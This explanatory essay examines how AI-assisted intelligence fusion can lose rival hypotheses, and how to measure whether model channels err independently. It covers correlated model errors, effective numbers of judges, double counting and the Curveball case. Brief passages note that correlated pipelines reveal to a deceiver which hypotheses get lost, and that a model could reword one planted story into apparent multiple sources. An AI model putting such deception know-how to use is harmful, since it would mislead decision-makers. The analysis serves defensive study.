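# Designing AI intelligence fusion to preserve rival hypotheses and dissent

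## Intelligence fusion and the points where rival explanations are lost

Intelligence fusion means combining reports and sensor data from several sources into one assessment or picture. Governments need it because decision-makers can rarely observe directly what a foreign army or a terrorist group is doing. Martin's *AI and expertise* describes how they delegate both observation and interpretation to a service that recruits informants, photographs missile sites from orbit and intercepts messages. Each method yields fragments. When analysts and software fuse these fragments, they determine which ones concern the same event, what the event was, and how much to tell the decision-maker.

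Fragments of intelligence often fit more than one explanation. Analysts call explanations that cannot all be true rival hypotheses, and the commander or minister who receives the final assessment typically hears only one. Much of that narrowing is useful, since nobody can act on four hundred raw reports. It becomes a problem when a plausible explanation is lost at a step where nobody chose to drop it. AI makes this problem more pressing because models can now select, translate and match reports and draft assessments, and a person who reads only the result is unlikely to notice what is missing.

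### From the garrison to the screen

Suppose about forty armored vehicles leave a garrison near a border before dawn. They may be going on an exercise, they may be a bluff meant to frighten the neighboring country or draw its forces to the wrong place, or they may be the front of an attack.

Collection already favors some explanations over others. A satellite passes over at a time the garrison's commander can predict, so a commander who was bluffing could stage the scene it photographs. No sensor covers the rail yard sixty kilometers back, where an attacking force would load ammunition. Nobody thought to request coverage there, because the vehicles have left for an exercise every spring for eight years.

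The next stage is selection, in which software ranks the thousands of images, intercepts and reports that arrive that day. One intercept records a supply clerk complaining about generators for a field hospital. An army expecting casualties has more reason to move a field hospital than an army on exercise does. But a filter trained on what analysts opened in past years could easily rank the intercept near the bottom.

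Extraction turns speech and images into database entries. A drone image becomes "40 tanks, heading west", and the entry has no field for noting that a dozen of them might be inflatable decoys. A translation model chooses "drill" for a word that can mean either "drill" or "operation", and "drill" is treated as fact from then on.

In matching, software decides which detections belong to the same object. A second sensor picks up a column thirty kilometers away at noon. If the software merges the two sightings, it shows one battalion on the move, which is consistent with an exercise. If it keeps them separate, it shows two battalions converging, which looks more like an attack. Matching can also go wrong by treating two reports from one informant as separate confirmations.

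A person or a model compares exercise, bluff and attack as explanations only at the inference step. By then the record contains a drill and one battalion, no decoys or hospital, and eight previous springs in which similar activity proved harmless. The comparison easily favors exercise, which is the right conclusion to draw from that record.

Then someone, or a language model, drafts the assessment, leads with the exercise explanation and cuts the paragraph on bluffing to save space. The last step is the common operational picture (COP), the shared display of forces and events that commanders use. It shows one icon with one label, which may have no room for a caveat even if the draft kept one.

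Small losses compound over seven steps. If a correct but unpopular hypothesis had a 90 percent chance of surviving each step, and the steps failed independently, it would reach the screen 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of the time. The 90 percent is invented, and real steps will not fail independently. Where one model does several steps, its failures probably occur together, which raises the overall survival rate somewhat but means that the same kind of hypothesis is repeatedly lost. Knowing which kind would help anyone planning a deception.

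### Never generated, pruned, or never shown

These failures all look the same to the commander, who sees one explanation stated with some confidence. But they have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Sometimes nobody thinks of the rival hypothesis. If extraction drops the decoys, the idea of a bluff may not occur to anyone downstream, and no log will record its absence. A person or system with other evidence, or other habits of thought, has to supply it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, raises the concern that writing with AI can reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior analysts learn to understand problems and form sound judgment. That back-and-forth is also where a colleague asks whether the column might be a bluff. The omission is hard to notice in the finished text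 because, according to the same article, AI-assisted analysis may contain coherent explanations and confident language that mimic human reasoning.

Pruning is a different failure, in which the system considers an attack, gives it a low score and deletes it. Some pruning is unavoidable, because the combinations multiply faster than any computer or analyst can follow them. But a deleted hypothesis can't gain from later evidence. Suppose an attack starts at 5 percent and the system discards anything under 10 percent. Three independent reports then arrive, each four times as probable if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the system had kept the hypothesis, the reports would have raised its odds from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of about 77 percent. Instead it stays at zero, and the system treats the three reports as oddities of an exercise.

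A hypothesis can also remain in the files but never reach the decision-maker. For example, analysts may put the probability of an attack at 15 percent while the decision-maker's screen shows only an exercise. This loss is the easiest to repair because the information still exists, and an auditor can find it by comparing the files with the display. But a better display cannot show the possibility of a bluff if nobody thought of it, and it can restore a deleted attack hypothesis only if the system kept the evidence and a record of the deletion.

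### A second channel or a second opinion

The obvious remedy is to ask somebody else, but how much that helps depends on what the other person receives. A channel is one route from evidence to judgment, with its own sources, processing and analyst or model. Suppose the agency hands the finished record on the garrison to another analyst, or to a model from a different company, and the second reviewer also concludes that the activity is an exercise. The reviewer worked from the same processed data, so they could catch weak reasoning, a neglected alternative or an overstated draft, but could not restore the hospital intercept or the decoys. Their agreement therefore provides very little evidence about errors made before inference.

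A second channel would request its own imagery, translate from the original audio and match the sightings separately. If it also concludes that the activity is an exercise, the agreement is stronger evidence. That evidence is weaker than it appears if both channels rely on the same informant or if the adversary staged the scene for both.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between a second opinion and a separate channel. A rough test is to suppose that one item in the record, such as the word "drill", is wrong, and ask whether the second analyst would have received the same wrong word. Error correlation, the degree to which two channels are wrong on the same questions beyond chance, measures this. An opinion from another model takes seconds, while a channel takes satellite time, linguists and perhaps days, so agencies will be tempted to get the opinion and count it as a channel.

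### What US rules already require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets their rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The fourth of the directive's nine tradecraft standards is analysis of alternatives, "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain events or phenomena". Analysts should identify plausible alternatives, assess them, and name indicators that would make each more or less likely. ODNI considers this particularly important where uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have a high impact, and the garrison is such a case.

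Other standards in the directive favor a single answer. Products should present a clear main message up front, and analysts should reduce ambiguity in their judgments. These standards are compatible with ODNI's requirements to acknowledge contrary information and bring significant differences between agencies to customers' attention. But a hurried writer can satisfy the demand for a clear message much more easily than the demand for alternatives. Suppose an analyst puts exercise at 60 percent, bluff at 25 and attack at 15. ODNI's scale of probability terms assigns "likely" to 55 to 80 percent, so "the vehicles are likely on exercise" is correct usage. But the sentence omits how the other 40 percent divides between bluff and attack, which a commander would treat very differently.

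Section 1017 of the U.S. Congress' earlier *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct, "as appropriate", alternative analysis, commonly called red-team analysis, of "the information and conclusions in intelligence products". Section 1019 requires an individual or office that had no part in producing the finished analysis to review it regularly and check, among other things, whether products include alternative analyses where appropriate.

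Both sets of rules apply to the product, the sixth of the seven steps. ODNI asks analysts to describe their sources and methods, including possible deception. An analyst who knew that a filter had discarded most of the day's intercepts could disclose it, but she may well not know. A red team that rereads the assessment and its cited evidence would seem to meet section 1017, though it gives only a second opinion. Neither the directive nor section 1017 requires an agency to build a second channel.

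### AI in the agencies by late 2026

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to draft key judgments, edit, compare drafts against tradecraft standards, and triage material for human analysts, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls that report fully autonomous, a stronger description than Defense One's.

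Triage selects the material analysts see, and a draft key judgment puts one hypothesis ahead of the others. Ellis said the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but analysts can do all the remaining thinking and still be limited to what the software left them. The check against tradecraft standards could help if it flags drafts with no serious alternative, but it adds little independent review if the same model wrote the draft.

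The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, has a chatbot called ChatDIA. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* describes it as the first of its kind on the top-secret Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communication System. DIA deployed it on a small scale in the fall of 2025 and expanded it that December. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, had found that the agency's AI projects were custom-built and isolated from one another, and in March 2026 DIA made a central organization for them permanent. Centralizing the projects is sensible, but it probably also removes some accidental variety, because separate tools, even if wasteful, share fewer faults than a single platform does.

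By August DIA was in a 90-day sprint to build its first enterprise AI platform and was adapting ChatDIA to support agents, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Kinney said how agents will interact is a "tradecraft" consideration that needs further work. This matters in the garrison case, because if the extracting agent passes "drill" to the matching and drafting agents without the original audio, all three share the same mistake.

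The supply of models is growing too. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection to put their AI on classified networks, with intelligence among the intended uses. Collins's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum in June that ordered intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and a mission center for AI that the National Security Agency has planned. These developments don't show how much of any given assessment a model now produces, and the agencies have published little that does.

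### Concurrent intelligence and the case for restraint

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) go further in *Emergent Intelligence*, proposing to replace the traditional intelligence cycle with a framework in which collection, analysis and dissemination run concurrently. Grunspan is a former director of the CIA's Digital Futures group and her co-authors are strategists there; the article gives their own views, not agency policy. They expect AI first to automate routine processing, then to become a collaborator, and finally to act as a strategic partner that helps shape what adversaries do. Teams of people and AI would draw on unified data and make their own decisions within their missions, while AI systems would route information between teams.

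An analyst torn between exercise and attack could turn a sensor on the rail yard within the hour, while the answer still matters. But if "exercise" is the early favorite and guides collection, analysts will direct the sensors toward signs of an exercise and will find some.

The unified data is a harder problem. Grunspan and colleagues describe each team as an independent node contributing its own insights, but teams that read the same processed data are independent only from inference onward. Grunspan and colleagues also count reduced redundancy as a benefit of integration, though a second channel would sometimes need the redundant records. They expect AI in the middle phase to "synthesize new data to fill gaps", but a synthetic estimate of the rail yard inferred from eight quiet springs would show a quiet rail yard. Congress took a different approach in the 2004 law, at least for terrorism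 information. It wanted a decentralized sharing environment with no single points of failure and no need to centralize the information.

Russo, a critic of the article, objects mainly to its aim of shaping adversaries' behavior, which he sees as mission creep away from the objectivity that Directive 203 requires. That aim also complicates fusion, because once an agency is trying to influence the garrison's commander, his vehicles may be moving in response, and the list of hypotheses has to include that possibility.

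*After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay in the national security outlet The Cipher Brief, favors a design that merges source handling and judgment into a single operation, and promises that analytic accuracy would become measurable. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, from the same outlet, describes intelligence as ceasing to be a product and becoming the environment in which people decide, though it expects trusted human judgment to become more valuable as a result. ODNI's standards apply to products, so if a commander instead questions a live system, it is unclear which of its answers would have to include an analysis of alternatives.

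Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, takes an opposing view in his short essay *Judgment Under Tempo*. He argues that where a platform favors fast, easily read output, analysts slowly find it harder to understand a problem in depth and to practice "epistemic restraint", which means not claiming more than the evidence supports. He thinks this pressure is structural, so nobody has to intend it, and that it rarely shows up as immediate error. His remedy is for analysts to choose explicitly their "posture", the stance they take toward a problem. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, fears the opposite failure, that without radical change the agencies could be obsolete before they know it.

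AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* documents the pressure of tempo in targeting. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Army doctrine teaches that a fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, while US forces in Operation Epic Fury were executing more than 1,000. He was comparing one cell with a whole operation, so the ratio does not measure what AI contributed. Still, 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which is less time than it takes to read and weigh a paragraph on the second-best explanation.

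It is less certain whether the platforms themselves weaken judgment. If the damage seldom shows up as immediate error, a good first year with a new tool is only weak evidence against Edmondson's claim, but this also makes the claim hard to refute. The reviews under section 1019 could test part of it by comparing how often products included a serious alternative before and after the introduction of a tool such as ChatDIA. That comparison would still miss any hypothesis that was dropped before anyone began to write.

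## Measuring whether two analytic channels are independent

An agency pays for a second channel on the garrison to catch the first channel's mistakes. The second channel can do that only by disagreeing, since nobody reopens a question when both channels give the same answer. So the agency needs to know how often the channels are wrong together, which depends on how often each one is wrong and whether their errors fall on the same questions.

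### Two channels and one false claim

Take a large set of claims that are false, for example "these vehicles are on exercise" in cases where an attack followed. Let p1 be the share of them that the first channel accepts, and p2 the share that the second accepts. Score each channel 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and let ρ be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. This is the error correlation. False agreement, the share of false claims that both channels accept, is then

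false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is what correlation adds.

Suppose one channel accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. A correlation of ρ between their errors adds about 6.5 × ρ percentage points to that rate.

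| Error correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better channel's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The last column is 1 minus the ratio of false agreement to the lower error rate. At a correlation of 0.69, the highest these two error rates allow, the weaker channel repeats every mistake the better one makes, so it is useless as a check. Because the scale nominally runs to 1, an official who sees 0.69 could easily conclude that some independence is left when there is none.

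The middle two correlations come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false claims in five datasets. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations with simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, partly because the families with a single model in the sample were less accurate.

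The gain was small mainly because these probes were wrong about one time in five. At error rates that high, about half of false agreement is chance overlap, which diversity does not reduce. If the two channels' error rates were 10 and 5 percent, chance would account for only 0.5 of the 2.9 percentage points of false agreement, and the same drop in correlation would remove nearly a quarter of the total. Diversity should therefore help more when an agency's channels are already accurate. Pairs in the experiment ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an agency would do much better to measure the pair it intends to use than to rely on the models having different makers.

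### Nine models worth about two

For more than two channels it helps to have one number for the whole group. The effective number of channels is

k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

where k is the number of channels and φ is the error correlation averaged over all pairs, now counting every wrong answer and not only acceptance of false claims. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household tell a pollster less than ten interviews in ten households. Averaging k independent estimates cuts the variance of the result to 1/k, but correlated errors leave a part that no amount of averaging removes. Two channels with a correlation of 0.36 are worth 2/1.36, or about 1.5. As k grows the number approaches 1/φ, so at 0.36 an agency could run a thousand channels and never get past 2.8.

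*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five of the models would be equivalent to 1.96 votes on average.

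To measure the effect of shared errors, Kohli simulated nine voters with the same individual error patterns who voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The real majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, 22 points lower and almost the same as the best single model, at 71.8 percent. On two related test sets the shortfall was 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the best single model beat the panel on both. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02 percent for independent voters. A commander told that all nine models answered "exercise" would probably not guess that the chance of error could be one in eleven.

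Even independent voters will tend to fail on the same hard questions. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall. Errors on questions that are easy for people but hard for every model still count as correlated, which seems right for an agency choosing between channels.

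Other ways of combining the votes closed little of the shortfall. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy, which requires an answer key, and Dawid–Skene, which estimates each model's error rates from the votes alone. At best, these two methods closed 11 percent of the shortfall. A third method, which gives less weight to models whose errors resemble the others', closed 21 percent on one test set but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

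Kohli also reports that human annotators reach an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice the models' figure. That comparison deserves some suspicion because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each question from a pool of a hundred people, rather than following the same ten people through the test. The calculation therefore leaves out any habit that one person carries from question to question, or that two people share. The answer key was also the majority view of those same hundred people, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct. The figure shows that people's answers are more spread out than the models', but it is not evidence about how independent two analysts in the same agency would be.

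Other tests have also found low figures for models. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li tested 32 models on the same kinds of questions and found they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth 1.65. A panel with a low figure can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

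Li and colleagues raise a subtler problem: the number depends on what counts as an error. Kohli's scoring treats all wrong answers alike. If the vehicles really were on exercise, a channel that answered "bluff" and one that answered "attack" would both score 1, although the difference would matter to a commander. Li and colleagues instead compared the models' answers with the full spread of human opinion. They found that 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would reproduce that spread as accurately as the 32 models did, while 4.2 to 6.5 would show as much variety in their errors. An agency that wants to preserve minority explanations has reason to look at these figures as well, but it shouldn't present the highest one as a measure of accuracy.

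They also found that picking the most accurate models is a poor way to build a panel. Replacing one or two of the top models with weaker ones raised the variety-based number by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored these panels on the same questions, which favors the result somewhat.

### When every channel is wrong

If at least one channel says "attack" and is right, an analyst can still find that answer in the files. If every channel is wrong, there is nothing to find. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions on which this happens:

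β = (questions that every channel gets wrong) / (all questions)

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that selecting among existing answers can't raise accuracy above 1−β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Majority votes and routers, which are programs that choose which model should handle each question, both return an answer that some model gave, so they are wrong whenever every model is wrong. The proof doesn't cover an analyst or a model that reads all the answers and writes a new one.

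The error rates and the correlation between channels determine β exactly when there are two channels, but not when there are three or more. Chen proves this with a small example, shown in the table, that has four equally likely questions and two groups of three models.

| Question | Wrong in group one | Wrong in group two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
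| 4 | nobody | A, B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as chance would predict. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the effective number of channels is the full 3. But β is 0 in group one and 25 percent in group two, while a majority vote is right on 25 percent of questions in group one and 75 percent in group two. Group one would do badly at producing a single answer, but at least one of its models is right on every question, so an agency that wants to preserve rival hypotheses could reasonably prefer it, provided that someone reads the dissent.

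Chen then measured β on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models are newer than most of Kohli's, but their errors were about as correlated, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.53 depending on the task and the pool. On competition mathematics, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, so β was 5.2 percent and no vote or router could score above 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, which left at most 11.2 points to gain. Chen also tried four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and an easier mix of questions, and they captured almost none of the available gain.

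With only 17 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for β is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent, just below that range, so the pairwise figures probably understate how often everything fails together, but by how much is uncertain. Chen's result for programming problems is based on five all-wrong cases out of 63.

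A few mistakes in the answer key would also matter at this scale. If the key was wrong for five of the 17 problems, the true β would be 3.6 percent. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9 percent of the questions in one image-understanding test, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. Some of those are probably errors in the key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, so somebody has to check each case by hand to tell whether the key or the models are wrong.

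The form of the question makes a large difference to how often every model is wrong. Among 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions in their own words, all of them failed on 10, an all-wrong rate (β) of 12.7 percent. A panel of five models graded these answers, and under the most lenient grading β fell to 3.8 percent. Using more models in the multiple-choice run itself made an all-wrong case less likely, but guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models picked randomly among four options, at least one would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Analysts aren't given four options that include the right answer, so agencies should expect an all-wrong rate closer to the free-response figure.

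A low β also doesn't guarantee that the right answer will be used. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so β was only 1.6 percent. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. On roughly one question in seven, then, at least one model had the correct answer but the majority vote was wrong. This is another case of the pruning failure, and a display that included minority answers would have kept the correct ones visible.

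### Finding shared errors without an answer key

The measures so far require knowing which answers were right. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which they call the consistency floor. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one, so the rate at which this happens is a minimum for how often they agree on a false claim.

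Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10 they also both accept the true claim, so the check certifies 6 percent. In the other 4 they both reject the true claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. From outside, a shared flip looks just like two models agreeing on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no analysis of the unlabeled verdicts can certify more than 6 percent.

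On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check certified between 30 and 78 percent of the false agreement in the models' stated answers. For the probes it certified only 5 to 39 percent, because probes trained on both claims of each pair seldom contradict themselves. A more consistent channel can therefore appear to have less false agreement on this test without being right more often.

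In the garrison example, the check would pair "the vehicles will cross the border this week" with "the vehicles will not cross the border this week". Pairing "exercise" with "attack" would be a mistake, because the guarantee holds only when exactly one claim is true, and both are false if the commander is bluffing. Even a well-made pair would do little against deception, because a successful deception leaves both channels confidently and consistently wrong, which is a shared flip. The check is easy to run and worth running before deployment, but a low score is weak evidence of how safe the channels' agreement is.

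### Why intelligence makes this harder

Agencies could find out which of their judgments were right by recording them and scoring them later. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most don't. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) describes resistance to rigorous measurement in the US intelligence community, where many prefer a critical review of the analysis.

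Intelligence forecasts can be scored against actual outcomes. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that one strategic intelligence unit had made over about six years, with subject experts tracking what happened. About 20 percent of the numeric forecasts were too vaguely worded to score clearly, and roughly 16 percent of forecasts had no number. The study measured one channel's accuracy. To calculate φ or β, an agency would also need a second channel to answer the same questions before seeing the first channel's answers.

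The events that matter most are also rare. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) lists this among several obstacles, including classification and outcomes that nobody can clearly call a success or a failure. If an agency scores 50 questions and finds no all-wrong case, it can be 95 percent confident only that β is below about 6 percent. To show with the same confidence that β is below 1 percent, it would need about 300 questions with no such case. The garrison question has come up once a year for eight years, and the answer was "exercise" every time. Two channels that said "exercise" each spring have made no errors, so the agency can't calculate a correlation between their errors. And if the channels warn of an attack, the government reinforces the border and no attack comes, the government may never learn whether the warning was right.

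The correlation between two channels' errors can also depend on what is true. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses the votes of 28 models in four tasks, allows errors to be more or less correlated in good cases than in bad ones. Such a difference seems especially likely in intelligence, because an adversary preparing an attack tries to mislead every channel at once, while an army on exercise has less reason to. Data from eight springs without an attack would then make the channels look more independent than they would be in a ninth spring when an attack was being prepared.

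One way around the shortage is to score channels on questions that resolve soon, such as whether the vehicles are back in the garrison by Friday. Friedman provides some support for this, having found similar biases on questions about present facts and about the future across more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 officials. But he measured overconfidence in individuals, and shared error may not carry over as well from one kind of question to another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out false agreements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had learned from and about 0.65 on other data.

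Forecasting tournaments are probably the closest public substitute for intelligence questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading model families on 568 forecasting questions. That figure measures errors in probabilities, so it would be wrong to use it in the formula for the effective number. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss 50 percent will have the same error every time, even if they reached their forecasts independently. On 113 tournament questions, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that combining models helped when they were both accurate and decorrelated, as one would expect from the false-agreement formula.

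Most other tests are less like analysts' work. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) has 5,525 questions about geopolitical and strategic reports, but the answers are in the reports, so a model has to find them and seldom has to judge between explanations. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberThreat-Eval* that analysts rarely receive their tasks as multiple-choice questions. *MA-Bench* (2026) comes closer, because a model must draft a military mission analysis from large and partly contradictory files. The best model got 62 percent of the required points, and most errors were omissions. All three measures can miss omissions, because they score answers to questions that somebody has already asked. If neither channel ever considers the possibility of a bluff, and nobody asks about one, the measures do not count this shared failure.

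Kohli gave nine models the same sentences, and Chen gave 67 models the same problems. In both experiments the text was genuine, whereas a real fusion system may also receive text that already contains errors. An encouraging φ from experiments like these would therefore be evidence only about the inference step. It would not reveal an error introduced earlier, such as a mistranslation of "drill" that both models received.

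## Separate data pipelines and reports that share a hidden source

Comparing two models' inputs will show whether both received the same mistranslated intercept. A shared source is harder to spot when its claim reaches the fusion system by several routes. Suppose a railway worker near the garrison tells his handler that soldiers are loading ammunition. He also tells a cousin, who informs for an allied service, and a journalist, whose article a web scraper collects. The system then receives three differently worded reports from different organizations. If it treats them as separate confirmations, it counts one man's claim three times, an error called double counting. In circular reporting, a closely related error, a claim returns to the agency that first issued it, and the agency mistakes its own report for confirmation.

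### What a copy is worth

Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10 before the reports arrive, and each report is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Reports from three workers who saw the loading independently would raise the odds to (5 × 5 × 5)/10, or 12.5 to 1 in favor, a probability of about 93 percent. Three copies of one worker's report would raise them only to 5/10, or 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 percent. A commander would probably move troops at 93 percent but might well wait at 33 percent.

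When two reports agree, their text alone can't settle how likely their claim is to be true, because that depends on whether one copies the other. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* for two reports, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, the claim is 70 percent likely to be true if the second report copies the first, and about 84.5 percent likely if the two are independent. A rule that uses only the text of the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

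Three reports with a common origin can also be worth more than one report but less than three independent ones. If three linguists transcribe the same noisy recording, they can catch some of each other's mistakes but can't correct the speaker's. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models this. If each transcript points to the truth five times in six, and the correlation between transcripts being right is 0.3, the model implies that three agreeing transcripts multiply the odds by about 12. That would leave the odds of an attack at roughly 1.2 to 1.

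### Curveball

In the best-known case, US agencies judged with high confidence in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because an Iraqi chemical engineer they code-named Curveball had described mobile factories for making them. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no evidence that the factories had existed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), written for the president, traces how his story spread.

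Curveball arrived at a German refugee center in 1999, according to a CBS News report that the National Security Archive summarizes. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, refused to let US officers question him, and passed his claims to DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him. Its officials regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could check whether the factories he described were technically plausible, but not whether he had ever worked in one.

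The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to multiple sources. There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied a single report. Defense HUMINT had already declared one of them a fabricator, and another recanted a year later. The sources were different people, not copies of one another, but a reader of the estimate could not have known that nearly all the reporting came from Curveball. Some of the apparent corroboration may also have been circular. A CIA officer who doubted Curveball pointed out that he could have learned some of his details from public sources. If so, analysts who found those details in the same sources had not independently confirmed his account.

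Doubts about Curveball spread much less easily than his reports did. A US officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was hungover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. The officer told CIA colleagues informally, but supervisors in the agency's operations directorate did not receive the officer's concerns by email until February 4, 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations. In 2001 the CIA learned that the foreign service considered Curveball "out of control" and could not find him, but it did not share this with analysts at other agencies. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts discounted the images, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

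In the fall of 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed other streams of reporting supported the assessment. A hidden shared source encourages this assumption, since anyone with one weak stream can suppose that someone else has a better one. The WMD Commission found that the criticism became less pointed when officials wrote it down and as they passed it up the CIA. Senior officials dispute what they heard, but the commission found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell.

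The failure with the known fabricator's report was simpler. Defense HUMINT issued a warning about him in May 2002 but neither recalled his report nor attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed. By July the report was back in use. The agencies also had no electronic record of which finished assessments relied on which sources, which made corrections difficult. Better records would have helped with all of this but might not have changed the judgment on Iraq. The commission mainly blamed analysts' strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons, which led them to accept thin evidence.

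### How AI multiplies one source

Defense HUMINT took 20 months to issue its reports from Curveball. An AI system can produce a hundred summaries of one document in minutes, or pass one agent's summary to another that treats it as a new report. Bara tested the effect of such repetition with a small language model that estimated fictional companies' revenue from short memos. With one report per memo, a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true figure 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports per memo, treated as independent, the interval narrowed so much that it contained the true figure only 26 percent of the time.

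Merging reports that look alike can fail to identify those that share a source. Bara tested software that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations. Rewording the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. In this deliberately artificial test, the software was therefore sorting by style. An adversary could have a model rewrite one planted story so that it passed for four.

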